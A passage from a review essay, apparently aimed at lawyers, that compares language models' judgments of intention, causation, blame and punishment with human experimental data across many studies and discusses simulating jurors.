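A model that predicts one kind of judgment well may predict a closely related kind badly. Almeida and colleagues found early evidence of this when they ran eight psychology experiments on four models released in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. The experiments covered intention, causation, deception, consent, moral values, the interpretation of rules and, in two cases, the effect of a bad outcome. Each model answered 100 times per study, or 200 times for consent. The instructions described the model as an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales, and told it to return a number without an explanation. They did not ask it to play a participant or forecast what people would say, so the researchers were testing how well the models' own judgments would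 serve as predictions.

GPT-4's judgments were the closest to people's overall. Its correlation with the human averages was 0.96 for deception and 0.92 for rule violations, but only 0.58 for consent, which was not statistically significant with nine averages to compare. People in the consent study thought that someone's agreement was no less valid if they could have thought it through but hadn't bothered. The models instead rated it as less valid, which is closer to the traditional view in philosophy and law that consent has to be autonomous.

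### The chairman without the disagreement

In the study of Knobe's chairman, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered on every run that he harmed the environment intentionally in the harm case and did not help it intentionally in the help case. Among Knobe's respondents, 82% gave the first answer and 77% gave the second. Llama 2 showed a weaker difference in the same direction. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 1 for the three unanimous models, 0.39 for Llama 2, and about 0.59 when calculated from Knobe's percentages. Three models therefore exaggerated the side-effect effect, and Llama 2 understated it.

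The three models' unanimous answers are adequate for predicting which answer most people will give, but they would mislead a lawyer into expecting a jury to agree. If twelve people were drawn at random from Knobe's respondents, about two on average would deny that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and the chance that all twelve would say he did is less than one in ten.

Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned the answers from the many published accounts of the chairman story. But GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time in six of the nine versions of the deception stories, and that study had not yet appeared in print. So a model can give nearly uniform answers that agree with the majority of people even when the story isn't famous.

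*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also tested newer models on Knobe's chairman experiment, as one of twelve classic studies run on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Its main score estimates the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The average was 0.40 across all twelve studies and 0.46 across the four in social psychology, including Knobe's. These averages don't show how the models did on Knobe's experiment, because the models tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost entirely, so a model could have matched Knobe's result and failed on the other three social psychology studies.

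Because models differ from one another, Liu and colleagues tried to restore the missing disagreement by mixing them, picking one of the ten at random for each answer. The scores fell to between 0.27 and 0.37, significantly below the median for single models. Mixing made the answers to each version of a story more varied, but it did not bring the difference between versions any closer to the difference in human answers.

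### Causation and the rule-breaker

Almeida and colleagues also reran Icard and colleagues' experiment with the motion detector and the three stories that share its structure. Like people, all four models raised the rule-breaker's causal rating when both acts were necessary. When either act was enough, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 lowered the rating, as people do (effect sizes of −0.48 and −0.33), but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro raised it (1.20 and 0.71).

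Yet only GPT-4's averages correlated significantly with people's across the 16 conditions, at 0.68, compared with 0.40 for Llama 2 and −0.01 for Claude 2.1. The small example below shows how a model can correlate well with people while getting half of an experiment backwards. The human ratings are Icard and colleagues' averages, and the model's are invented.

| Condition | People | Invented model |
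|---|---|---|
| Both acts needed, rule broken | 5.61 | 6 |
| Both acts needed, no rule broken | 3.37 | 4 |
| Either act enough, rule broken | 3.25 | 5 |
| Either act enough, no rule broken | 4.18 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.69, mostly because both columns have their highest value in the first row. The invented ratings come from a crude rule of starting at 4 and adding a point or two if Billy did something forbidden. GPT-4's real answers were much like this. It returned 4 in every condition without a violation, whether the detector needed one person or two. It gave a higher rating for a violation in both cases, but the increase was larger when both acts were necessary.

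The best-known result in this line of research is that people pick out forbidden acts as causes. A model that applied this result everywhere would be right about the two-person detector and wrong about the other detector. On Icard and colleagues' account, a broken rule only changes which alternative people imagine, and what follows from that alternative depends on how the detector works. A model that raises its causal ratings by a fixed amount whenever someone breaks a rule leaves out this dependence.

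The omission could matter in a real dispute. Suppose two factories each release enough waste to kill the fish in a river, and one has no permit. If people reason about the river as they did about the detector, they will see the factory without a permit as less of a cause than if it had one, whereas GPT-4's pattern predicts that they will see it as more of a cause.

There is fairly little evidence about each model, because a hundred runs spread over 16 conditions leave about six per condition. In the either-act case, the confidence intervals for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 include zero, so their apparent success could easily be chance. The intervals for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro exclude zero, but Almeida and colleagues can't say whether these two models moralise causation more than people do, respond less to causal structure, or combine the two differently. GPT-4's constant rating of 4 suggests that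 causal structure had too little influence. These models date from 2023, and a current model might well get the reversal right.

Even models of that period responded to some features of causal structure. In *Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues compared a cause in the middle of a chain with a cause that produces several effects side by side. The 320 human participants rated the cause in the chain as stronger, and so did GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous, although the structure should not affect how strongly a cause produces any one effect. GPT-4's trouble with the motion detector therefore seems to come from having to combine causal structure with a broken rule, which fits its poor results on interactions in Cui and colleagues' replications.

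### Estimating the weight of each factor

The motion-detector study tests two factors. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares people and models on many more, using 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 stories, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62, it is whether an act was morally permissible. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no. Expert annotators marked the factors in the causal stories, such as whether an event was abnormal or whether the agent acted or failed to act. The factors in the moral stories came from the original papers.

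Nie and colleagues classed people's judgment of each story as yes, no or ambiguous, counting it as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes. GPT-4's answers matched people's on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on the moral stories. GPT-4 could reply that it was not sure, but the researchers took only one answer per story from the chat models, because ten trial answers to the same story had always been identical. On the causal stories where people leaned one way, GPT-4 was only somewhat better than chance at distinguishing a yes from a no.

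An overall score doesn't show why a model and people disagree, so Nie and colleagues estimated the weight that each factor carries. The measure is called the average marginal component effect. For a factor with two values, such as whether the harm was inevitable or avoidable, it is

weight = average "yes" with inevitable harm − average "yes" with avoidable harm.

Harm is inevitable when it would have happened even if the agent had done nothing. In one story, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and the other people in a building, so he will die whether or not someone kills him first. As an invented example, suppose people call the act permissible 60% of the time when the harm is inevitable and 45% of the time when it is avoidable. The difference, 0.15, is the weight of inevitability. A model's weight is the same difference, calculated from its average probability of answering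 "yes". If a model's averages are 0.70 and 0.30, the weight is 0.40, so inevitability affects its answers much more than people's. In the actual results, the weight of inevitability was far larger for ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 than for the other models.

The subtraction isolates one factor only if the two groups of stories are otherwise alike on average. If most stories about inevitable harm involve pressing a button and most about avoidable harm involve pushing someone, the estimate will also include the effect of physical force. Nie and colleagues hoped that drawing stories from many papers would balance the other factors, but they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates. They treat any weight whose confidence interval includes zero as inconclusive.

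People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gave abnormality even more weight, while the smallest models gave it none. People also put more weight on broken rules than on departures from what usually happens. GPT-4 and Claude v1 did the same, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the reverse. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model showed a clear preference for either. Claude v1 and ChatGPT weighted factors differently even though they were trained similarly, both with human feedback.

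Misreading the stories explains at most some of these differences. Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain 20 of their wrong answers each, and checked whether the explanations got the facts of the story right. The small model text-curie-001 misstated the facts in 11 cases and GPT-4 in none. A model's explanation may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer, but it does show whether the model can restate who did what. GPT-4 apparently understood the facts but weighed them differently than people did.

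These weights come from models of 2023 and earlier. A somewhat later model did no better on the causal stories overall. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes 142 of these stories. The model must give the answer that most people would give, so the task is prediction. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45% right. It missed 10 of the 48 stories where people said yes, 24 of the 49 where they said no, and 44 of the 45 on which they were divided. Its errors on the clear cases leaned towards finding a cause where people did not. A lawyer would be most interested in the divided cases, because a good argument might change the outcome.

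### Newly written dilemmas

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, addressed the problem of unbalanced stories by generating matched ones. They began with a diagram of causes and effects and had GPT-4 fill it in with people, actions and harms. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. A program then assembled the pieces into eight versions by varying three things: whether the loss of the park is a means to the improvement or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or would happen anyway because of a city mandate, and whether Noor renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so. Fifty scenarios gave 400 items, none of which could have appeared in the training data of the models they tested.

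A hundred people judged items from ten of the scenarios, rating how permissible the conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm. They saw more intention when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect, by 0.19 points, and more when it was avoidable than when it was inevitable, by 0.33 points. They also rated the conduct less permissible in those cases, by 0.09 and 0.24 points respectively. The researchers had also expected people to judge acts more harshly than omissions, but found no sign of this. They suspect that people see failing to stop a colleague differently from letting a natural process continue.

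GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 reproduced this pattern, including the lack of a clear difference between acts and omissions. Nie and colleagues, however, had found no clear preference between means and side effects in the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the difference in results must come from the materials or the procedure. Matched versions of one scenario reveal a small effect much better than a comparison of unrelated stories does, so an apparent gap between people and a model may be due to a weakness of the test.

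The models predicted people's judgments of permissibility better than their judgments of intention. When asked about intention, they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. The two models also agreed with each other less about intention (a correlation of 0.30) than about permissibility (0.63). Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories used to test it. It could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it generated both at once, so the researchers had it write the stories for each separately. Like MoCa, the study is dated, since both models it tested are from 2023.

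### Where the side-effect effect arises

None of these experiments shows how a model acquires a human-like pattern. To find the origin of the side-effect effect, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three small open models. The pretrained versions had only learned to predict text, while the fine-tuned versions had been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Each version rated 80 short stories 283 times each, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional). Half the stories had harmful side effects and half had helpful ones. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring.

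| Rater | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

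The gap was small before fine-tuning and clear afterwards. Smaller versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same change, and in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07. The human figures are rough because they come from an earlier study in which only 22 people rated 20 of the stories. Raimondi and colleagues say their results are consistent with evidence that models amplify human biases. The two larger Gemma models fit that description, but Llama and Mistral had only about half the human gap. All the fine-tuned models in the table also rated helpful side effects as much more intentional than people did.

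These results are hard to explain if models simply pick up the side-effect effect from human writing, because the pretrained versions had already learned from a vast amount of it. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is latent after pretraining and that fine-tuning brings it out by rewarding consistent evaluations. Another possibility is that the pretrained versions followed the instructions poorly, as pretrained models often do. A model that gives middling ratings whatever the story will show no asymmetry, regardless of what it has learned about intention. Pretrained Mistral gave harmful side effects an average rating of 3.61, although the agents knew what would happen, which looks more like a failure to do the task than a different judgment of intention. Showing the pretrained versions a few rated examples first would help to separate the two explanations.

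The researchers next looked inside the models, which pass text through a stack of layers that each add to a running internal state. In the fine-tuned versions, this state differed between harmful and helpful stories mainly in the middle and later layers, while in the pretrained versions it differed little at any layer. Raimondi and colleagues then ran the same story through both versions, replaced the fine-tuned version's internal state at one layer with the pretrained version's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the calculation. They repeated this for every layer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. For a further check of the models' general abilities, they made the replacement at layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma.

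They conclude that the effect is located in a small set of layers, but the replacement shows only that the fine-tuned upper layers do not produce the effect on their own when they start from a pretrained state. The state at layer 15 depends on all the layers below it, so replacing it undoes everything that fine-tuning had changed up to that point. The replacement also undid other effects of fine-tuning. Average performance on four general tests fell by only about one percentage point, but Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, dropped from 56% to 46%, close to the pretrained version's 43%.

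Raimondi and colleagues treat the effect as a bias and its removal as a repair, which takes a side in the dispute over Knobe's result. Whether or not the effect is a bias, people's ratings of these stories differ by about three points, and a model that shows no difference will predict those ratings poorly.

### Reading intention inside a model

Yu and colleagues tested much newer models and examined their internal states in a different way. Their benchmark has 7,639 questions in Chinese and English about how responsible or blameworthy someone is, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". Some stories follow templates from psychology, and others are rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their conflicts. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings, without knowing that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The general lets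 a platoon leader choose the building, and the platoon leader, who knows about the workers, picks the one they are in. A soldier who also knows carries out the order.

The best of 32 models, Grok 4.3, chose the same answer as the psychology experts 58% of the time. Most models matched the exact level of responsibility more often than the exact level of blame, but they were better at ranking the people in a story by blame than by responsibility. For instance, a model might correctly rank the platoon leader above the general but assign both the wrong level. Among the 23 open models, larger ones agreed with the experts more.

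Each story also has labels for five factors from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. The labels record whether the agent acted intentionally, acted freely, foresaw the outcome or should have, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Yu and colleagues trained probes on five small open models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "intentional", from a model's internal state, in this case the state just before the model answers. For the template stories, they trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth, so it could not succeed by recognising the plot. Accuracy for intention and obligation approached 90% in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes predicted foreknowledge less accurately, especially in the two smallest models.

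A probe may find information that the model never uses. To check, the researchers pushed the model's internal state slightly in the direction that a probe associates with a factor and checked whether the model assigned more responsibility or blame, and whether it assigned less when they pushed the opposite way. As controls, they used no push, a push in a random direction, and a push in a direction derived from a probe trained on shuffled labels. At 60% and 80% of the way through the layers, pushes for intention and obligation shifted the answers as the theory predicts in all five models, for both responsibility and blame. The capacity to prevent the outcome had the least consistent influence. In the Qwen models, foreknowledge affected judgments of responsibility but not of blame.

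Compared with a high correlation, this is better evidence that a model's answers depend on some of the same considerations as people's. But the five models that Yu and colleagues probed have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to Grok 4.3 or other large models. The results also don't address the side-effect effect, because "intention" in this benchmark means performing an act deliberately, whatever its consequences, and Knobe's chairman starts the program deliberately in both versions.

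The label for foreknowledge is too coarse for criminal law because it covers both an agent who knew what would happen and one who merely should have foreseen it. That distinction can separate recklessness from negligence. Even a model that represented this factor perfectly might not predict how lay people would treat a defendant who never noticed the risk.

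## Predicting judgments of blame and punishment

Almeida and colleagues tested whether their four models from 2023 show the outcome effect, as people do, by rerunning two experiments from Kneer and Skoczeń (2023). Participants in both experiments answer the same six questions about the same material. In one experiment, each participant learns a single outcome, and in the other, each sees a bad outcome alongside a harmless one.

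### One outcome or both

In the single-outcome experiment, participants first estimated the risk of harm. One group then learned that harm had occurred, and the other that it had not. Both groups rated how likely the harm had been, how much reason the agent had to expect it, how reckless and how negligent the agent was, and how much blame and punishment the agent deserved. Because the groups' first estimates were similar, a later disagreement about the risk shows hindsight bias, meaning that the outcome changed how people saw identical conduct. The outcome significantly affected every rating except recklessness, and the largest effect was a Cohen's d of 0.83.

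GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave higher ratings after a bad outcome on all six questions, with effects between 1.43 and 5.97. The effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings was 5.77, although its risk estimates had not differed significantly before it was given the outcome. Gemini Pro's ratings of the risk changed with the outcome, but its ratings of the agent's negligence, blame and punishment did not. Only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 answers were usable, so its results are weak evidence.

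Variance compression explains part of the exaggeration. The standard deviation averaged 0.88 for the models' answers and 1.62 for people's. If people's answers had varied as little as the models' did, the largest human effect would have risen from 0.83 to about 1.5, which is near the bottom of the models' range. This estimate is rough because the averages pool different models and questions, but it suggests that the models' biggest effects also reflect a wider gap between the ratings.

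The experiment with both outcomes tested whether people still saw a difference when they could tell that the conduct was the same, and mostly they did not. Ratings of risk, recklessness and negligence differed only slightly between the two outcomes (by at most 0.26), while ratings of blame and punishment differed more. The models differed in how they responded to this change of design.

| Rater | Risk, recklessness and negligence | Blame and punishment |
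|---|---|---|
| People | Small effects of the outcome | Larger effects |
| GPT-4 | No significant effect | Higher after the bad outcome |
| Gemini Pro | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Claude 2.1 | Weaker than with one outcome, but mostly still large | Stronger than with one outcome |
| Llama 2 | Mostly stronger than with one outcome | Stronger than with one outcome |

A defence lawyer might wonder whether jurors would find less negligence if they first imagined the same conduct ending harmlessly. GPT-4's pattern predicts that this would remove the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence, which is roughly right for people, whereas Llama 2's predicts that it would strengthen the effect.

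The correlations do not show this. Every model's answers correlated more strongly with people's when it was given both outcomes (0.82 to 0.96) than when it was given one (0.44 to 0.84). Gemini Pro reached 0.95 without reproducing the effect on blame or punishment at all. The correlations are based on averages that include a probability out of 100 and ratings out of 7, so part of the agreement may reflect only the different scales.

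Models' ratings are not always more extreme than people's. Almeida and colleagues also asked the models to rate from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise Knobe's chairman deserved. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did. Claude 2.1, which had shown the largest single outcome effect, distinguished between the two versions less than people did and gave the helpful chairman exactly 3 on every run. A correction for harshness that works for one question may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

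### Responsibility without consequences

Newer models can be more lenient than people when a judgment of responsibility has negative consequences. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations, and compared the answers with human ratings from Chan and colleagues (2024).

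In the first vignette, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A receives it because Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can lead to kidney failure. People and models rated Patient B's responsibility from 1 to 5.

| Patient B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
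| Not receiving the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all configurations, the average for the behaviour was 4.43. When Patient B had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis, people lowered the three ratings by 0.08, 0.33 and 0.79 points, and the models lowered them by similar amounts (0.11, 0.46 and 0.89).

In the second vignette, respondents chose which patient should get the kidney or left it to a random draw. Patient B had stopped the behaviour, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same prospects of recovery as Patient A. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A and 3.2% chose Patient B, leaving about 29% for the random draw. The models chose the random draw in 82.6% of trials. On a 7-point agreement scale, the models gave higher ratings than people to the claim that deciding by Patient B's behaviour would be unfair (5.61 against 3.90), and lower ratings to the claim that Patient B would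 be at fault for missing out (2.90 against 4.84).

Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a gap between judgment and consequence, in which models accept that the patient is responsible but do not act on that judgment. Their figures do show a gap, but it is smaller than the headline averages suggest, because in the second vignette the models also rated Patient B less responsible for the kidney failure than people did (3.89 against 5.17). Much of that difference comes from whether Patient B could have known the risk, which the researchers also varied. When Patient B knew, the models' responsibility rating was 5.07, close to the human average. When Patient B neither knew nor had easy access to the information, it fell to 2.08, while people's ratings hardly changed. But even when Patient B knew the risk, the models' average rating of fault was only 3.82, about a point below people's overall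 average.

The preference for a random draw depends somewhat on the format. It fell to 64% when the researchers put each question in a separate conversation. In another test of five models, "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance" were nearly as popular as the original wording. A majority (59%) also picked the third option when it read "decline to choose", which suggests that some of the preference is reluctance to pick a patient rather than a belief in lotteries. This reluctance is fairly specific, since models rarely opted for a coin flip in an earlier kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues (2025), where the patients differed in age, dependants or general health.

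Extended reasoning did not bring the decisions closer to people's. It raised ratings of responsibility for the illness and for missing the kidney, and increased the share of random draws from 81.5% to 88.0%. The researchers also examined written reasoning from five configurations. In 97% of the cases where a model rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose the random draw, the reasoning acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. Fairness may not have been the real reason, but the models had not simply overlooked the patient's conduct.

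The study did not test how models would predict criminal punishment, and its results do not show this indirectly. Hosseini and colleagues point out that legal responsibility carries consequences by its nature, while a patient's responsibility for an illness need not. A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to refuse one of them, although both have a claim to treatment. A criminal court does not choose which of two people to punish, and it has no equivalent of the random draw. A person can consistently believe that smokers deserve the same chance of a transplant as anyone else and that burglars deserve prison.

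The models' sensitivity to what a person knew seems more likely to matter in criminal cases, because guilt often depends on mens rea, the defendant's state of mind. If that sensitivity carried over, models would predict too much leniency towards defendants who did not know what they were risking. But people may not usually be as indifferent to knowledge as they were in the kidney vignette. In Cushman's welding story, what Jenny believed explained half the variation in blame. People's judgments could therefore change as much as the models' predictions when the subject moves from smoking to crime.

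### Paying to punish unfairness

Some models punish more than people do when the task is explicitly to punish a wrongdoer. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They used an economic game in which one player divides 30 points with another while an observer watches. The observer has 10 points and can spend between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Since the observer gains nothing by this, economists treat the choice as a measure of how much someone will give up to enforce fairness.

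All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more at 16:14 than at 15:15, but their punishment was about as high at 16:14 as at 20:10. They also responded less to the cost of punishing, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did.

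A researcher who used these models to predict punishment would therefore correctly forecast that observers object to unfairness, but would predict similar punishment for trivial and serious slights. The models' weak response to the number of points a punisher must give up is harder to interpret, because a person in the game loses those points and a model loses nothing. It might be fairer to compare how many points people and models think somebody else should give up.

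Participants in the main experiment also rated on a grid how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, before and after deciding. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues removed these questions for some participants. Both people and models punished more when they reported their feelings, and the increase was larger in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people. People also punished more after rating their emotions than after solving a maths problem on an identical grid, so placing numbers on the grid does not explain the increase in people.

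The researchers conclude that emotion guides the models' decisions, but the result can be explained without assuming this. Once a model has reported a very negative reaction to a 16:14 split, the conversation contains a condemnation, and punishment is the natural continuation of that text. Under either explanation, a model will answer more harshly when a survey asks about anger before punishment, so simulated studies need to keep the original order of the questions.

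### Anger from an unrelated source

Anger can also affect judgment when it has nothing to do with the case. In experiments from the late 1990s, people whom researchers had made angry assigned more blame and punishment in unrelated legal vignettes. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tests for the same effect in several open models, chiefly the small Qwen3-4B. In one vignette, a used-car salesman named Dave sells a car he knows has a hidden defect, and the repair later costs the buyer $1,000. The model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed that Dave should be blamed and, in a separate prompt, that his punishment should be severe.

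The researchers induced anger either by telling the model in the prompt to take on an angry state of mind or by adding a pattern associated with anger to its internal state while it worked. Under induced anger, Qwen3 recommended harsher punishment, as people had. Without extended reasoning, the effect of the internal change shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. Another model family, Olmo 3, responded weakly or inconsistently to the angry prompts but strongly to the internal change.

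This agreement with people concerns only the direction of the effect, since the human findings come from earlier studies with other vignettes. The manipulation also may not have produced anger specifically. Angry people recommend less welfare assistance for others, but the same manipulations often made models recommend more. Tak and colleagues suggest that the models' "anger" may have included moral outrage or compassion. For a lawyer, the direction of the effect probably matters less than its instability, since a prompt's tone can change the punishment a model recommends even when the facts of the case stay the same. The lawyer also cannot enter the jurors' own anger on the day of a trial into the prompt.

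### Motives and circumstances

Malle and colleagues argue that blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons. The five models in Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study differed from people in the reasons they attributed. All five attributed a stronger desire to help others to a physician who reported the fraud than to one who kept quiet, but people did not.

The average ratings for each version of the story show where the models went wrong. The table gives ratings from people and models given the story as a recent event in their own team.

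| Rater | Silent physician: self-interest | Silent physician: good character | Newspaper source: wish to harm | Newspaper source: good character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.80 | 2.70 | 3.68 | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.05 | 3.46 | 1.32 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.73 | 2.53 | 1.76 | 4.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.78 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.14 | 4.09 | 2.63 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.64 | 2.19 | 1.67 | 4.55 |

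People suspected that the physician who went to the newspaper wanted to hurt or humiliate someone. Every model rated this motive as less likely than people did and rated the physician's character more favorably. The physician who stayed silent is closer to a defendant, and the models erred in both directions when judging this case. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the silent physician as more selfish and worse in character than people did, while Llama 3.1 8B rated the physician much more favorably on both.

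Motives also carried different weight in the models' ratings than in people's. Holding the other motives constant, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a drop of 0.13 to 0.15 points in people's ratings of character. In four of the five models, the association was significantly weaker. These are only correlations between ratings that each respondent gave together, and many of the models' ratings were near the top of the scale, which can distort such estimates. Still, the difference matters to anyone who wants advice on how to argue a case as well as a forecast. For example, a prosecutor who asked one of these models whether to stress a whistleblower's spite would probably be told that it makes little difference.

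A defendant's circumstances can mitigate blame as well. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how circumstances affect whether models choose to break a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas. One spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and another replaced strangers with family or other close relations. They put each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers. The measure was simple:

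shift = probability of breaking the rule in the variation − probability in the original.

Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that were strict about the original dilemmas moved about as much as lenient ones. On average, the models responded most to stated consequences and least to relationships. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the order was reversed, with shifts of 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for consequences.

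If the same pattern held for blame, models would underestimate how much more people excuse a father who smuggled medicine for his own child than a man who did it for a stranger. This is an extrapolation, because Sauter and Schirmer asked which action to take, not how much blame it deserved. The human figures are also imprecise because each participant read only one version of a dilemma, which leaves about 33 people per version if the researchers divided them evenly.

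A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to its agreement with them on the shifts. The small model OpenHermes 2.5 matched people's leaning on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts for vivid suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's leaning on 50% of the originals, but its shifts for vivid suffering correlated with people's at only 0.20. A lawyer choosing a model to test a plea in mitigation should therefore check how well it predicts changes in people's judgments, since a model that is accurate on the basic case may not predict those changes well.

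### Training toward approved answers

Many of these errors may arise because developers train models to give answers that people approve of from an assistant. Such an assistant would give two patients an equal chance, think well of a whistleblower, object to any unfair division and be slow to break a moral rule. In Sauter and Schirmer's original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule, and the newer releases from most developers leaned further that way.

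Hosseini and colleagues accept that training probably encourages models to choose the random draw, but doubt that it explains everything. The models they tested called allocation by behaviour unfair rather than just declining to choose, and extended reasoning strengthened the pattern. This is a good argument against a superficial habit of avoiding controversy, but a weaker one against training as the cause, because training can also teach a model to state and defend a principle, and to apply it more consistently when it reasons for longer.

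The outcome effect fits the explanation less well. A cautious assistant should be reluctant to punish bad luck, yet outcomes affected the judgments of most of the 2023 models far more than they affected people's. People may approve of an assistant that condemns a tragedy, but if approval can explain both unusual harshness and unusual leniency, it cannot be used to predict which will appear in the next case.

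Another possible explanation is that models exaggerate whatever most people would say. That would explain the large outcome effects and perhaps the all-or-nothing punishment of unfair divisions. It does not explain the kidney case, where the models overwhelmingly chose an option that fewer than a third of people wanted, or why every model attributed a helpful motive to the whistleblower when people did not.

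Differences between models also make any single account harder to defend. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to Patient A and never chose the random draw, and the five models in the whistleblower study gave different answers on whether the silent physician was selfish. Training may still be responsible, since developers train their models differently, but then it is not pushing all of them towards the same approved answers. Wu and Dreher leave the cause open, listing as possibilities the training text, later training, how the models read the prompt and how they use the scale.

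Two comparisons would narrow these down. Researchers could run the same vignettes on pretrained and fine-tuned versions of one model, as Raimondi and colleagues did for the side-effect effect. They could also ask a model who should receive the kidney and, separately, what most people would choose. If the model answers the first question with the random draw and the second with Patient A, it can predict the public's choice even though its own answer differs, and changing the prompt would be enough to improve its predictions. If it answers both with the random draw, its prediction of the public's choice is wrong, and only human data can correct it.

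## Simulating jurors and verdicts

A simulated juror is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a juror would. It receives the same material as a mock juror and returns a verdict. Because a verdict reduces the likelihood of guilt to a choice between guilty and not guilty, a model can come close to people's average estimate of that likelihood and still convict far less often than they do.

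### Four ways to build a simulated juror

In the simplest method, the researcher tells the model that it is a juror, gives it the case and asks for a verdict. This requires no human data, but it simulates the same juror every time, and repeated runs differ only as much as the temperature setting allows.

A persona prompt adds traits such as age, race, income or politics, so that different runs stand for different people. The researcher needs a list of traits in realistic proportions, and models have been poor at inventing one. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 for panels of twenty jurors that reflected an American federal jury pool. One juror was 102 years old and worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ. Another was Michael Scott, a character from the television comedy *The Office*. Supplying census and employment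 figures made the jobs and proportions more plausible. In informal tests, though, a simulated Latina nurse was still more likely to bring up discrimination, and a simulated white veteran often stressed law and order.

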